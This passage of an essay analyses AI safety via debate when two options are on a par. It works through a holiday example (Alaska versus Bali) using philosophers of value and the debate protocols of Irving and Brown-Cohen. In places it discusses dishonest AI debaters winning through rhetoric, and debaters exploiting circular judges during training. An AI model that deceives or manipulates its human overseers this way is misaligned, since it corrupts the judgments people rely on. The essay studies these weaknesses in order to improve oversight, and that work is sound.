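Chang has an abstract version of the small-improvement argument that seems to spare the debaters such judgments. She considers a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, running from one clearly worse than a career in philosophy to one clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, some legal career in the series must be neither better nor worse than the philosophical one. The two can't be equally good, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. Chang acknowledges that the argument resembles a sorites and defends it against that charge separately. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that some salary has this property. Alice could use it to argue that at some price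 Alaska is neither better than Bali, nor worse, nor equally good, but she would still have to show that this is true at the actual price.

Bob's task is easy when his counterexample is a fact. A judge can see that a closed airport rules out Bali. His task is also easy when one trip is much better on everything that matters, but it is difficult when the advantage is small. If Bali is better by less than the judge can detect, Bob may present a good counterexample and the judge may not recognise it.

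Bob's failure to convince the judge is therefore strong evidence of parity only if he usually succeeds when he is right. Suppose half the pairs of trips people debate are on a par and Bali is better in the other half. If Bob convinces the judge in 90 per cent of the cases where Bali is better and 10 per cent of the cases where it isn't, his failure raises the probability of parity from 50 to 90 per cent. If he succeeds in only 30 per cent of the cases where Bali is better, because its advantages are usually slight, his failure raises the probability to just 56 per cent.

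A debate could give stronger evidence than the careful search by Chang's hiring committee that neither option is better, because Bob is rewarded for finding a difference and nobody on the committee is. But a skilled Bob could also persuade the judge that a trivial advantage is decisive. That would raise the 10 per cent figure in the calculation above, and a judge who often makes this mistake will miss cases of parity.

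### Why not say "50 per cent"?

For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A debater who thinks that neither trip is better would be wrong to give "Alaska is better" a probability of 50 per cent, though that might be tempting because it sounds modest and even-handed.

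Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, asks how people should choose when they know that two outcomes are on a par. Someone who is certain of this assigns probability 0 to the first outcome being better and probability 0 to the second being better. Someone who assigns 50 per cent to each is instead certain that one of the outcomes is better but has no idea which.

| Claim | Probability if parity is certain | Probability if one trip is better but nobody knows which |
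|---|---|---|
| Alaska is better | 0 | 50% |
| Bali is better | 0 | 50% |
| Neither is better and they are not equally good | 100% | 0 |

The two columns call for different behaviour. A traveller might believe that warmth has one correct weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Alaska and Bali then each score 5.5 on average, so she has no reason to favour either. Alaska+ scores 5.7 on average, so the small discount should settle her choice, and she should be willing to pay for information about the correct weight. If the trips are instead on a par, the discount need not settle her choice, and there is no correct weight to learn about.

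Schoenfield defends a principle called LINK for cases where only the value of the outcomes matters. If you are rationally certain that one option will bring about more value, you must choose it. If you are rationally certain that neither will, you may choose either. A doctor who knows that kale and spinach are equally harmless to you, and that neither will make you healthier than the other, oversteps by insisting on spinach.

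Surprisingly, LINK can permit an option that has lower expected value on every admissible way of valuing the outcomes. A donor must choose between a meal programme for the homeless and an arts programme at a school, and knows that the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The donor could also give a stranger a lift by going east. Going east therefore has the higher expected value on every admissible valuation, because the lift adds value whichever office is there. But the donor knows that adding the lift to either charity does not make it better than the other. Neither direction will lead to a better outcome, so LINK permits the donor to go either way.

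Schoenfield uses this to reject all the decision theories proposed for parity at the time, since they all imply that the donor should go east. Many people will feel that the donor should go east, because the lift is a reason to do so and there is no comparable reason to go west. They can reject LINK on that basis, but they would still have to accept the probabilities in the table, which follow from being certain of parity and don't depend on LINK.

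A debater who is unsure whether the trips are on a par can give a probability for each possibility, such as 20 per cent that Alaska is better, 20 per cent that Bali is better and 60 per cent that they are on a par. If it reported only the 20 per cent for Alaska, it would seem strongly confident that Bali is better. Probabilities are harder to assign on the vagueness view, because it is unclear what probability to give a claim that is neither true nor false. It is then better for the debater to say that the claim is indeterminate than to pick a number.

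### What the formal guarantees assume about human judgment

Mathematical guarantees for debate depend on what people would say if asked. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for some disagreement among people at intermediate steps. It models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no and may answer the same question differently each time. In one example, the debaters review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice might leave out a study and claim that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks people and checks whether the share is close enough to three-quarters.

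The final answer has to be clearer. If people carried out the whole procedure themselves, it would have to end in "yes" with a probability above 2/3 whenever the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 whenever it is no. The guarantee doesn't cover questions where the probability falls in between. When it applies, Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if she honestly defends a correct "yes", and at most 2/5 of the time if she dishonestly defends an incorrect one. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates raises a 60 per cent chance of the right result to about 98 per cent, but leaves a 50 per cent chance unchanged.

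Parity alone doesn't put a case outside the guarantee. Whether Alaska and Bali fall in the gap depends on the question the judge asks. If people must name one trip, and each trip gets about half the answers, the guarantee doesn't apply. But the judge could ask separately whether Alaska is better and whether Bali is better. If well-informed people mostly say no to both, each question has a clear answer, and together the answers show that neither trip is better.

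Forced choices can also lead to a false ranking when the guarantee covers them. Suppose each person picks a weight on warmth at random between 0.3 and 0.7 and names the trip with the higher total. If both of Alaska's scores rise by one point, from (2, 9) to (3, 10), Alaska wins at every weight below about 0.571, so 68 per cent of people name it, which is enough for a clear "yes". But Bali still wins at the higher weights, so neither trip is better. The guarantee is that debate will reproduce the answer people would give, and here that answer wrongly ranks Alaska above Bali.

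Polling more people can bring a close question above the threshold, but debating it then offers no real saving over asking all of them directly. If 51 per cent of people would name Alaska, a majority vote among 1,001 of them names it about 74 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. But the procedure must also meet a limit on its sensitivity to small shifts in opinion. If nobody's chance of saying yes to any question changes by more than ε, the chance of a final "yes" may change by at most Kε, for some number K. The debate needs a number of human answers proportional to K². For a majority vote among N people who are almost evenly split, K is about 0.8√N, so the number of answers needed grows in proportion to N.

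*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol in which one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low. In the last round the judge answers 0 or 1, and Alice's reward is the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right. The protocol's guarantee covers only questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check.

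Bob can learn to report parity correctly under these rules. If he gives "Alaska is better" a probability of 50 per cent and the judge answers 0, Alice gains half a point for having called his estimate too high. He does better to give both "Alaska is better" and "Bali is better" a probability of 0. But this works only if the judge may reject both claims. If the judge has to name a trip and Bob can't predict which, 50 per cent is his safest estimate, and it doesn't show whether the trips are on a par or he just doesn't know which is better.

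Close arguments can also fail in this protocol and its successor. Li and colleagues imagine that Alice defends a claim by saying that 50 out of 99 published papers support it. One mistaken paper would reverse the majority, so Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to error, and she loses. A claim backed by two-thirds of the papers is less fragile. It can be false only if at least a sixth of all the papers are flawed, and in that case Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing it by checking one cited paper at random. But Alice would lose if she argued that Alaska is better because 50 of 99 considerations favour it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol also rejects such arguments, even correct ones, and they regard this as erring on the side of safety. It would stop a debater from winning with a ranking based on so narrow a count. But it would also stop one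 who was right that Alaska is slightly better, so a rejected argument is weak evidence that the trips are on a par.

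## Can argument move a judge from parity to a single correct verdict?

Suppose the judge begins a debate convinced that Alaska and Bali are on a par and ends it by ruling for one of them. Something a debater said must have made the difference, and it may have done so in any of these ways.

| A debater points out or urges that | What changes |
|---|---|
| the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali | The facts the judge knows |
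| she is going in January with small children | The respect of comparison |
| warmth cannot matter that much to a sensible person | The range of admissible weights |
| this should be the year she stands up for wild places | What the judge is committed to |
| dawn over a glacier is a sight nobody forgets | Perhaps only the judge's mood |

In each case the verdict may be wrong, and even a correct verdict may answer a question the traveller did not ask.

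### New facts

Irving and colleagues designed debate to supply missing facts, as in the exchange about the passport. If the trips are on a par once all the relevant facts are known, no true statement can show that one is better. So when new facts rightly move a judge from parity to Bali, the judge must have started with incomplete descriptions of the trips. The verdict is about the trips as they are, which is what the traveller wanted to know.

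But most facts are too small to make a single verdict correct. In the model where warmth may have any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, suppose Alice reveals that Bali will be cool and wet, which lowers its warmth score from 9 to 7. Each trip still wins at some weight in that range. The score would have to fall below 5 for Alaska to win at every weight. A judge who rules for Alaska because of the rain alone is treating the trips as if they had been exactly equal, in which case any disadvantage would decide between them.

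A debater can also change the options. The tree of possible arguments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes the remark that the traveller can reschedule. Bali in March is a different trip from Bali in January, and it could be better than Alaska even if the January trip is on a par with Alaska. The passport only affects whether she can go to Bali. If she can't, Alaska is the only trip left to choose, but that doesn't make it the better holiday.

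### A narrower question

An act that promotes equality and an act that promotes liberty may be incommensurable in overall value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second is clearly better if the question is which does more for liberty. Similarly, Bali can be a better beach holiday than Alaska while the two are on a par as holidays. A debater who cannot win on the original standard of comparison therefore has a motive to replace it with one on which its side wins.

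It can be hard to tell whether an argument clarifies the question or replaces it. In one of Irving and Askell's sample debates, one side says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer and the other replies that it is January. If the traveller always meant to go in January, the reply clarifies her question. If she had no date in mind, the debater has picked one for her, and the verdict holds only for that month. Similarly, if she is taking the children, "goodness as a holiday for her" already included a long flight with toddlers, and a judge who had not thought of them was comparing the wrong things. If she only might take them, a verdict for Alaska applies only to that case and leaves her original question open.

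Irving and Askell ran into a related problem when they tested debates between experts in theoretical computer science. A lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. In their next attempt, they let a judge ask questions throughout. A judge comparing holidays would need to ask the traveller some of those questions.

### Arguing about the weights

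If Alice can show that no sensible version of this traveller would give warmth a weight above 0.45, then Alaska wins at every remaining weight. A verdict for Alaska is then correct and answers the original question. The judge mistakenly thought the trips were on a par because some inadmissible weights had seemed admissible.

Ruling out the extremes is not enough. A range from 0.45 to 0.55 is much narrower than the original one, but each trip is still better on part of it. A range from 0.3 to 0.51 makes Alaska+ better than Bali without making Alaska better than Bali.

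Alice might appeal to a general principle, but Chang gives a reason to doubt that this will work in hard cases. *Grounding practical normativity* (2013) considers the principle that you should aid victims of harm unless you would have to sacrifice too much. The principle explains why you should give up your shoes or your laptop to save a drowning stranger. It doesn't settle whether you should give up your leg or your life's work, because it doesn't specify how much sacrifice is too much. Chang thinks people refine such principles by settling hard cases one at a time, so they can't use the principles to settle those cases. A principle such as "a holiday should be a change from ordinary life" would probably rule out a few extreme weights but none in the middle of the range.

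Or Bob might appeal to the traveller's past choices. "You prefer hot to cold" is one of the moves in Irving and Askell's debate tree. Her choices are good evidence of what she will enjoy, which is a fact about the trips, but weaker evidence about the weights. On Rabinowicz's analysis of parity, a preference for warm places may be one of several she could rationally have, so having it does not make the others unreasonable.

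On the ignorance view, there is always a correct weight, but there may be no argument that reveals it. Chang imagines Jane, choosing between a career in painting and one on Wall Street. Some philosophers would have to tell her that she has most reason to be a banker and that "that's just how things are". Chang uses this to criticise theories on which all reasons come from facts independent of the will. Such truths are also a problem for debate, because an honest debater who knew one would have nothing to say in its defence, and a dishonest opponent with a plausible story about wilderness could easily win.

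### Given reasons and created reasons

When arguments about the weights run out, Chang thinks a person can still settle the matter by creating new reasons. *Grounding practical normativity* distinguishes *given* reasons, which people discover, from *will-based* reasons, which they create by committing themselves. Suppose you can either donate a work bonus to Oxfam or spend it on a faster laptop. If your given reasons favour Oxfam, you can still commit to the laptop's speed and so create a reason to buy it. This narrows the gap, but you should still donate. If your given reasons favour neither option and are not equally strong, the same commitment may leave you with most reason, all things considered, to buy the laptop.

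So commitments work only where given reasons do not fully settle the comparison. For Chang, this includes cases where two options are on a par and cases where one is better but by no definite amount. In the second case, a commitment can change how strongly reasons favour the better option, but it cannot make them favour the other option.

Committing to something is more than believing that it matters, wanting it, or deciding to do it. Chang compares it to naming a baby, where the parents' decision to call him Winston makes Winston his name. But a person who commits also puts herself behind what she has chosen, as people do with a spouse or a cause. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can give it up later. She can also choose without committing, which *Hard Choices* calls *drifting*. For example, she might go to Alaska because it is easier to book,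 without standing behind anything about the trip.

A traveller might make Alaska the right holiday for herself by committing to wilderness. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which summarises a talk by Chang, describes commitment as making an option more valuable than it was before. "Alaska is better for her" could then be true at the end of a debate though it was false at the start, so Alice could not honestly have given it as her opening answer. If the traveller was asking how the trips compare apart from any commitment of hers, they are still on a par.

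Raz gives the will a role too, but he doesn't think it has to create a reason. In his example, someone chooses between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and she wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to have it, but he thinks her want can make it rational to choose the pear. *Hard Choices* argues that this view faces a dilemma. If her want was relevant from the start, it already counted when she compared the fruit, and Raz is counting it twice. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in gives her a different choice, in which the pear is simply better.

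Chang mentions in a footnote that Raz could reply that a choice is rational as long as there is some reason for it and no decisive reason against it. Choosing the pear passes that test without counting what the chooser wants, and her want only explains why she took the pear. On this reading, a judge who settles on Bali by an act of will has chosen Bali, but it is still false that Bali is better.

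### Whose commitment counts?

The judge may not be the person going on holiday, and Chang's example of Jane shows why this matters. Reasonable people disagree about which career Jane should choose, and Chang suggests that each of them is imagining what they would commit to in her place. One concludes that he would have most reason to be a banker if he were Jane, and another concludes the same about being a painter. Both may be right about themselves, but neither has learned what Jane has most reason to do, because that depends on a commitment only she can make. A judge who rules for Alaska on the traveller's behalf may also be imagining what they themselves would commit to, and another equally careful judge might rule for Bali.

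In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares letting AI make such choices to living by your parents' plans. The plans need not be bad, but you become the person your parents wanted. Chang adds that no machine, however sophisticated, can commit for us. If that is right, an AI judge's ruling cannot give the traveller a will-based reason to go to Alaska. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that rely on multi-objective optimisation, a standard technique for pursuing several goals at once, cannot even identify incommensurable options.

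The traveller could agree beforehand to accept whatever the judge decides, as firms do in arbitration. Her agreement would then give her a reason to follow the verdict, but that reason would be just as strong if the judge had said "Bali". If the judge is ruling for a family, its members may have made different commitments. Chang's theory is about what a person can do with her own reasons, so it doesn't settle whose commitment should prevail.

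When the traveller is her own judge, the commitment is at least made by the right person. A debater may have talked her into it, but that alone doesn't make it less hers, since friends talk each other into things all the time. *Hard Choices* suggests a partial test. Someone who goes to law school because it is safe, or to please her parents, has drifted if she doesn't stand behind those reasons. A traveller who says "Alaska" because Alice has worn her down has drifted too. Another useful question is whether she would still stand behind wilderness after learning that Alice was trained to win and that Bob could have made an equally stirring speech about warmth.

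Even Jane may find that hard to answer. Chang thinks people can commit to something without noticing and be wrong about what they have committed to. Jane may see herself as a free-spirited artist when she is really committed to financial security.

Using such commitments to train debaters creates a further problem. Suppose Alice keeps winning because she inspires judges to commit to wilderness. Training will then teach the system to open with "Alaska". A later user sees only that opening answer, which was correct for the judges because they had committed to wilderness, but the user has made no such commitment.

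Rhetoric can also win without producing any commitment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) keeps an argument's evidence and conclusion fixed and varies only its style. If changing the style reverses the verdict, the reasons offered did not decide it. This is a fault in any debate, but it is harder to correct when the trips are on a par. If Bali were better, Bob could answer Alice's eloquence by showing why, but if neither trip is better and the rules make him argue for Bali, he can only try to be more eloquent.

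### Can people create reasons at all?

Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. One worry is that people could use it to justify anything. G. A. Cohen raised this worry against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that all reasons come from the will. He argued that on her view, a Mafioso could give himself decisive reason to shoot a rival's kneecaps off. Chang's version avoids this result because the Mafioso's given reasons forbid the shooting and his will cannot overturn them. He would still have slightly more reason to shoot than before. Chang accepts this because she thinks it takes little to have a reason, as opposed to having most reason.

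Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes a case that this restriction does not cover. Jane's given reasons favour neither of two careers, and she commits to banking because it will let her disappoint poor loan applicants. Banking is a permissible career, so nothing in her given reasons stops this nasty consideration from settling the choice. A traveller could likewise commit to Bali because it will make her sister miserable. Chang could add a moral limit on what people can commit to, as Schaab recommends, but her theory would then give the will less freedom.

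Schaab's main objection is that created reasons may not bind anyone. Say the traveller commits to wilderness on Monday and books Bali on Tuesday. If she can drop a commitment at will, booking Bali seems to drop it, so she has not broken it. But if nobody can ever go against a created reason, it is doubtful that it is a reason. Chang can reply that commitments have side effects. By Tuesday a friend may have bought a ticket to Alaska, and the traveller would be letting him down. That is a reason to go, but it is a given reason rather than a created one. Schaab proposes instead that committing means holding yourself accountable, so you owe it to yourself to follow through until you release yourself.

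People seem to break commitments they still have. Someone committed to giving up smoking may light a cigarette without changing her mind about giving up. Chang distinguishes committing from deciding, so her theory can allow for such cases, but Schaab is right that it needs to explain what keeps the commitment in force once the person has decided otherwise. On either account the commitment can end, so if "Alaska" is correct only because the traveller committed to wilderness, it may stop being correct when she releases herself from that commitment.

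### "Which is better?" and "Which may I choose?"

A traveller may only want to know which trips she would be justified in choosing, without needing to rank them. Philosophers have proposed several rules for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the strictest *optimisation*. The economist Amartya Sen contrasts it with *maximisation*, and Chang defends a third, *comparativism*.

| Rule | When you may choose an option | If the two trips are on a par | If they are incomparable |
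|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | It is at least as good as every alternative | Neither | Neither |
| Maximisation | No alternative is better | Either | Either |
| Comparativism | It is better than, equal to or on a par with every alternative | Either | Neither |

Suppose Alaska, Alaska+ and Bali are all available, and Bali is on a par with both versions of Alaska. Write ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than". The options that satisfy optimisation and maximisation are

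O = {x : ∀y x ≽ y} = ∅

M = {x : ¬∃y y ≻ x} = {Alaska+, Bali}.

None of the three trips is best, but the question "which may I choose?" still has a useful answer. Alaska+ and Bali are both permissible choices, and Alaska is not, because Alaska+ is better. Debate can test this. If Bob has to name a better trip than Alice's, she loses with Alaska and wins with either of the others. Her win shows that her trip is undominated, meaning that no available alternative is better, but not that it is the only correct answer.

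Chang rejects maximisation because one option may be no worse than another only because the two can't be compared. When options are equally good, a rational person can *pick* one, since reasoning has shown that it doesn't matter which she takes. When they are incomparable, there is no such conclusion, and she can only *plump* for one without guidance from reason. Chang's example is Sartre's young man, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If Sartre is right that no reasons or values exist before the choice, reason can't guide the young man. But that seems a poor model for choosing between incomparable holidays. Raz thinks there are good reasons for each holiday, enough to justify choosing either.

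A *satisficer*, who looks for an option that is good enough, can avoid the comparison. A judge could say whether Alaska is good enough, and then whether Bali is, without ranking them. This works well for holidays but less well when the stakes are high, because many people would then want to know that nothing better was available.

If the traveller may choose either trip, a forced verdict for Alaska at least recommends something permissible. Chang would still object to a judge who reaches it arbitrarily. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that how two options relate can make it permissible to flip a coin when the chooser is uncertain, or when the options are incomparable or their ranking is indeterminate, but never when they are on a par. But Chang also allows people to drift, and it is not obvious why a traveller may go to Alaska because it was easier to book but not because a coin came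 up heads. Perhaps a drifter is acting on something that counts in favour of the trip, though ease of booking counts for very little.

### What the judge would say after ideal reflection

A supporter of debate might reply that the correct verdict is what the judge would say under ideal conditions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines alignment this way, by what a fully informed and unhurried person would answer in reflective equilibrium. In a side note, Irving and Askell leave open whether some actions are objectively and universally good, since no one can yet train an AI system on that. If the judge would say "Alaska" in reflective equilibrium, then "Alaska" is correct by this standard, and there is no further fact for it to match.

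But even after endless reflection, the ideal judge might conclude that neither trip is better and that they are not equally good. "Neither" would then be the correct verdict by the supporter's own standard. If the rules forced her to name a trip, her answer would be due to the rules and not her reflection.

Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to survive reflection, and they say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is even well defined for humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If he is right, there may be no single set of preferences left once the errors are gone. Irving and Askell also suggest that some correct answers are local. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be right in one community and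 not in another. "Correct for this judge" is a sensible standard when the traveller is judging her own holiday, but it gives her little reason to accept someone else's verdict.

Even a single judge may reach different final verdicts depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose she hears about the glaciers first and comes to care deeply about wilderness. When she later hears about the beaches, she finds them pleasant but irrelevant. Had she heard about the beaches first, she might have come to care about warmth and felt the same way about the glaciers. She learns the same facts either way. If R(σ) is the verdict she reaches after hearing every argument in the order σ, ideal reflection gives a single answer only if R(σ) is the same for every σ.

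If the verdict varies with the order of the arguments, a supporter of the standard could pick one order as the right one, but would have to explain why. Or they could count a verdict as correct only if every order leads to it. In this example that rules out both "Alaska is better" and "Bali is better", just as neither trip wins at every admissible weight. They could also say that each verdict is correct for the traveller who heard the arguments in that order, but then the debate would have helped to make its own verdict correct.

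If the order of arguments changes the verdict, this suggests parity only once bias has been ruled out. A judge who gives too much weight to whatever she hears first is biased, and an ideal judge would have overcome that bias. But order can also matter because of a commitment, which is not a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Nien-hê Hsieh's suggestion that a successful career may require a favourable attitude towards what is good about it, after which the attractions of a rival career no longer apply in the same way. Someone who becomes a musician and then cares less about the rewards of law has not made a mistake that further reflection would correct. Even if every order leads to Bali, the reason may still be a bias that works in all of them.

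If each new speech can change the judge's verdict, neither side has reason to stop, and the winner may be whoever speaks last before the limit. The case for short debates is also weaker here, because it assumes that one line of argument can stand in for the rest. If a different line would have led the same judge to a different verdict, Alaska's win on this one is no evidence that it would have won on the others.

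## What happens when many forced verdicts are combined?

If Alaska and Bali are on a par, a forced verdict for either recommends a trip that the traveller may choose. But several such verdicts together can lead her to Alaska when she could have had Alaska+, which is better. This matters because debate combines verdicts. In the vacation game, a winning answer has to hold up against every alternative. Irving and colleagues also suggest saving human time by training a model to predict people's verdicts and judge most debates.

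### Parity is not transitive

Bali can be on a par with both Alaska and Alaska+, although Alaska+ is better than Alaska. Unlike equality, parity is therefore not transitive.

So a judge who can declare ties must not treat them as equalities. If ties are not allowed, the judge must pick a winner in both of the pairs that are on a par, and the two rulings may be inconsistent.

### Three judges

The following example is not a published result. Suppose Alaska, Bali and Alaska+ are the only possible answers. Three judges all rule correctly that Alaska+ beats Alaska, but they treat the other two pairs differently.

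The *circular judge* rules for Alaska over Bali and for Bali over Alaska+. This could easily happen, since each debate follows its own line of argument and the rules don't require the judge to compare the two. The judge might choose Alaska over Bali for its wilderness. In the debate between Bali and Alaska+, both sides might start talking about money because of the discount, and Bali might win because its food is cheap.

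Every answer now loses to another, so if Alice answers first, Bob always wins. Irving and colleagues suggest debaters could speak simultaneously if speaking order gives one side an advantage. With a win worth 1, a loss −1 and identical answers 0, Alice's payoffs are then as follows.

| Alice's answer | Bob says Alaska | Bob says Bali | Bob says Alaska+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bali | −1 | 0 | 1 |
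| Alaska+ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which Alice names Alaska, Bali and Alaska+. To avoid losing on average, she needs c ≥ b in case Bob says Alaska, a ≥ c in case he says Bali, and b ≥ a in case he says Alaska+. All three hold only if

a = b = c = 1/3.

Under optimal play, debaters therefore name plain Alaska a third of the time, even though the judge always rules correctly between Alaska and Alaska+. Training might not reach this equilibrium. The best reply to Alaska is Alaska+, the best reply to Alaska+ is Bali, and the best reply to Bali is Alaska, so two systems learning from each other could keep cycling through the three answers. Irving and colleagues worry about a different cycle, in which debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies, and start lying again. They note that training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes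 prevents such cycles. Here it could at best bring the debaters to the equilibrium, where they would still name Alaska a third of the time.

The *ranking judge* breaks ties with a fixed ranking that always puts Alaska+ above Alaska. Two of the three such rankings have Alaska+ at the top, and the third has Bali. The top answer beats both others, so optimal play always names it and never names Alaska.

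The *coin-flipping judge* tosses a fair coin whenever two trips are on a par, so the expected payoff is 0 whenever either debater names Bali. It differs from 0 only when one debater names Alaska and the other names Alaska+. If Alice ever names Alaska, Bob can gain by naming Alaska+, so optimal play again avoids Alaska. Any mixture of Alaska+ and Bali, the only two undominated options, is optimal.

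The coin-flipping judge gives the same result for any finite list of trips, as long as "better than" is transitive. An undominated trip never loses on average, and it always beats the trips that are worse than it. Every dominated trip is worse than some undominated one, so a debater who sometimes names a dominated trip will lose on average to an opponent who names an undominated trip that is better than that one.

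The coin-flipping judge does no harm here, even though its verdicts are completely arbitrary. The circular judge does harm because its verdicts are inconsistent in a way that debaters can exploit. A judge who flips a coin once for each pair and then always repeats the result can become circular by accident, since one of the four equally likely outcomes of the two flips produces the circle. An AI judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair could behave like this. With five destinations like Bali, each on a par with both Alaska trips, the chance of at least one such circle would be 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76 per cent.

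The ranking judge has a different drawback because it can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose the ranking comes from a single weight on warmth between 0.3 and 0.7, and the list also includes a cruise that scores 5 for both warmth and wilderness. The cruise's total is always 5, but at every weight Alaska or Bali scores at least 5.5, so the judge never chooses the cruise. Yet Alaska and Bali each fall to 4.1 at one end of the range, so neither is better than the cruise across the whole range. A traveller might sensibly choose the cruise as a compromise, and Bradley argues in *Pick the sugar* that a theory of choice should leave room for such options.

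### Forced verdicts as training data

A model that reads a whole debate and predicts the winner may simply copy the circular judge. Developers can instead give each answer a single score. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, chooses scores s so that the probability that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sₓ − s_y))).

Scores can't reproduce circular verdicts. If the circular judge rules on each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all the same, because raising the predicted probability of one verdict lowers that of another. The model then rates Alaska and Alaska+ as equally good, even though the difference between them is the only real one the judge found.

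The coin-flipping judge's verdicts produce another distortion. Alaska+ wins every debate against Alaska, and each of them wins half its debates against Bali. The best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for Alaska+, 0 for Bali and −0.76 for Alaska. The model therefore predicts that Alaska+ beats Bali 68 per cent of the time and that Bali beats Alaska equally often, although the judge decided both comparisons by a fair coin. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because the error comes from putting every trip on one scale. Debaters trained on these scores would learn to favour Alaska+ over Bali. This wouldn't harm the traveller if she only wanted a good trip, but she would get a false answer if she asked how the two compare.

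A model can easily fit the ranking judge's verdicts, but they don't show which rulings reflect a real difference and which only break a tie.

Wang explains that a single reward function makes any two options either equally good or one better than the other. Some systems instead use Pareto optimisation, which keeps an option unless another is better on one objective and no worse on the rest. This doesn't identify incommensurable options either, because preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both survive the test, though nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Wang also describes how self-driving cars choose a path by combining safety, comfort and progress into one number. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. Scores fitted to forced verdicts would likewise set how much warmth counts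 against wilderness, without anyone having defended that weighting.

### A series of permitted swaps

Philosophers discuss a related problem called cyclical choice, a version of the money pump. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone chooses a career in music over one in law, later moves to a slightly worse legal career, then to a musical career slightly worse than her first, and finally pays to return to her first musical career. Each move seems permissible because none of them trades a better career for a worse one.

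Chang calls such cases "value pumps" in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, and points out that they don't arise when the options are equally good. Someone who repeatedly swaps equally good things still has something as good as what she started with. Peterson (2007) argues in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* that because value should guide choice, a person who treats options as on a par can be exploited through a value pump.

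Debates could lead the traveller into the same trouble. Suppose she holds a ticket for Alaska+ and asks whether to exchange it for Bali. The next day she asks whether to exchange whichever ticket she then has for Alaska. The circular judge tells her to exchange both times, so she loses her discount. The ranking judge never leads her to Alaska. The coin-flipping judge does so a quarter of the time, because both tosses have to come up for exchanging. So fresh coin tosses, though harmless when debaters name their answers simultaneously, can do harm when the traveller acts on one verdict before asking for the next. A knockout tournament in which Alaska+ first meets Bali and the winner then meets Alaska gives the same results.

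According to the encyclopedia, Nien-hê Hsieh answers the problem of cyclical choice by arguing that the reasons for pursuing a career are also reasons against constant switching. Someone who keeps switching is hardly pursuing either career, and a career needs continued engagement to succeed. This argument works less well for holidays, since exchanging a ticket before departure needn't spoil either trip.

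Broome's reply applies whatever the options are. He holds that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over every less attractive musical career, including any that becomes available later. She may still change her mind, but then she must disown her earlier choice. Broome finds the switch puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. The traveller could therefore exchange Bali for Alaska if she now thinks she was wrong to give up Alaska+.

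Chang thinks that a commitment can give the traveller a reason to stay with Bali. *Parity, interval value, and choice* adds that what a person is permitted to choose can depend on her other choices. If the traveller has chosen Bali over Alaska+, she is no longer permitted to choose Alaska over Bali, although someone who never made the first choice is.

Bradley develops this idea with a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. One box contains safari tickets and another contains tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to keep. Suppose the holidays are incommensurable and $50 doesn't change that. If you put the money with the safari tickets, neither box is better on Tuesday, so you may apparently take the scuba tickets. But then you have given up $50 for nothing, since you could have put it in the scuba box. Bradley concludes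 that an option can be undominated and still be impermissible. When preferences don't settle a choice, a rational person chooses in a way that fits her earlier choices.

Adam Elga objects to a similar proposal that relies on plans. He argues that the choice on Tuesday is the same whatever happened on Monday, so the history shouldn't matter. Bradley can answer that history matters only where present preferences leave the choice open. This limit seems reasonable, because the person then doesn't have to give up anything they prefer to follow an earlier pick.

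These replies are hard to apply in debate because the judge would need to know what the traveller has already chosen, and Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. One remedy is to give the judge a record of the traveller's choices. Another is for the judge to recommend an exchange only when the new trip is better, which would keep the traveller from losing her discount. That rule can't help with Hedden's boxes, because on Tuesday you don't yet hold either holiday.

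### Hare's two boxes

The problem becomes harder when nobody knows what each option will bring. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks how to choose between gambles whose prizes cannot be ranked. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, describes a version with two holidays, say, Alaska and Bali. Someone has tossed a coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in which of two closed boxes. The large box also contains a dollar, which is not enough to make either trip better than the other.

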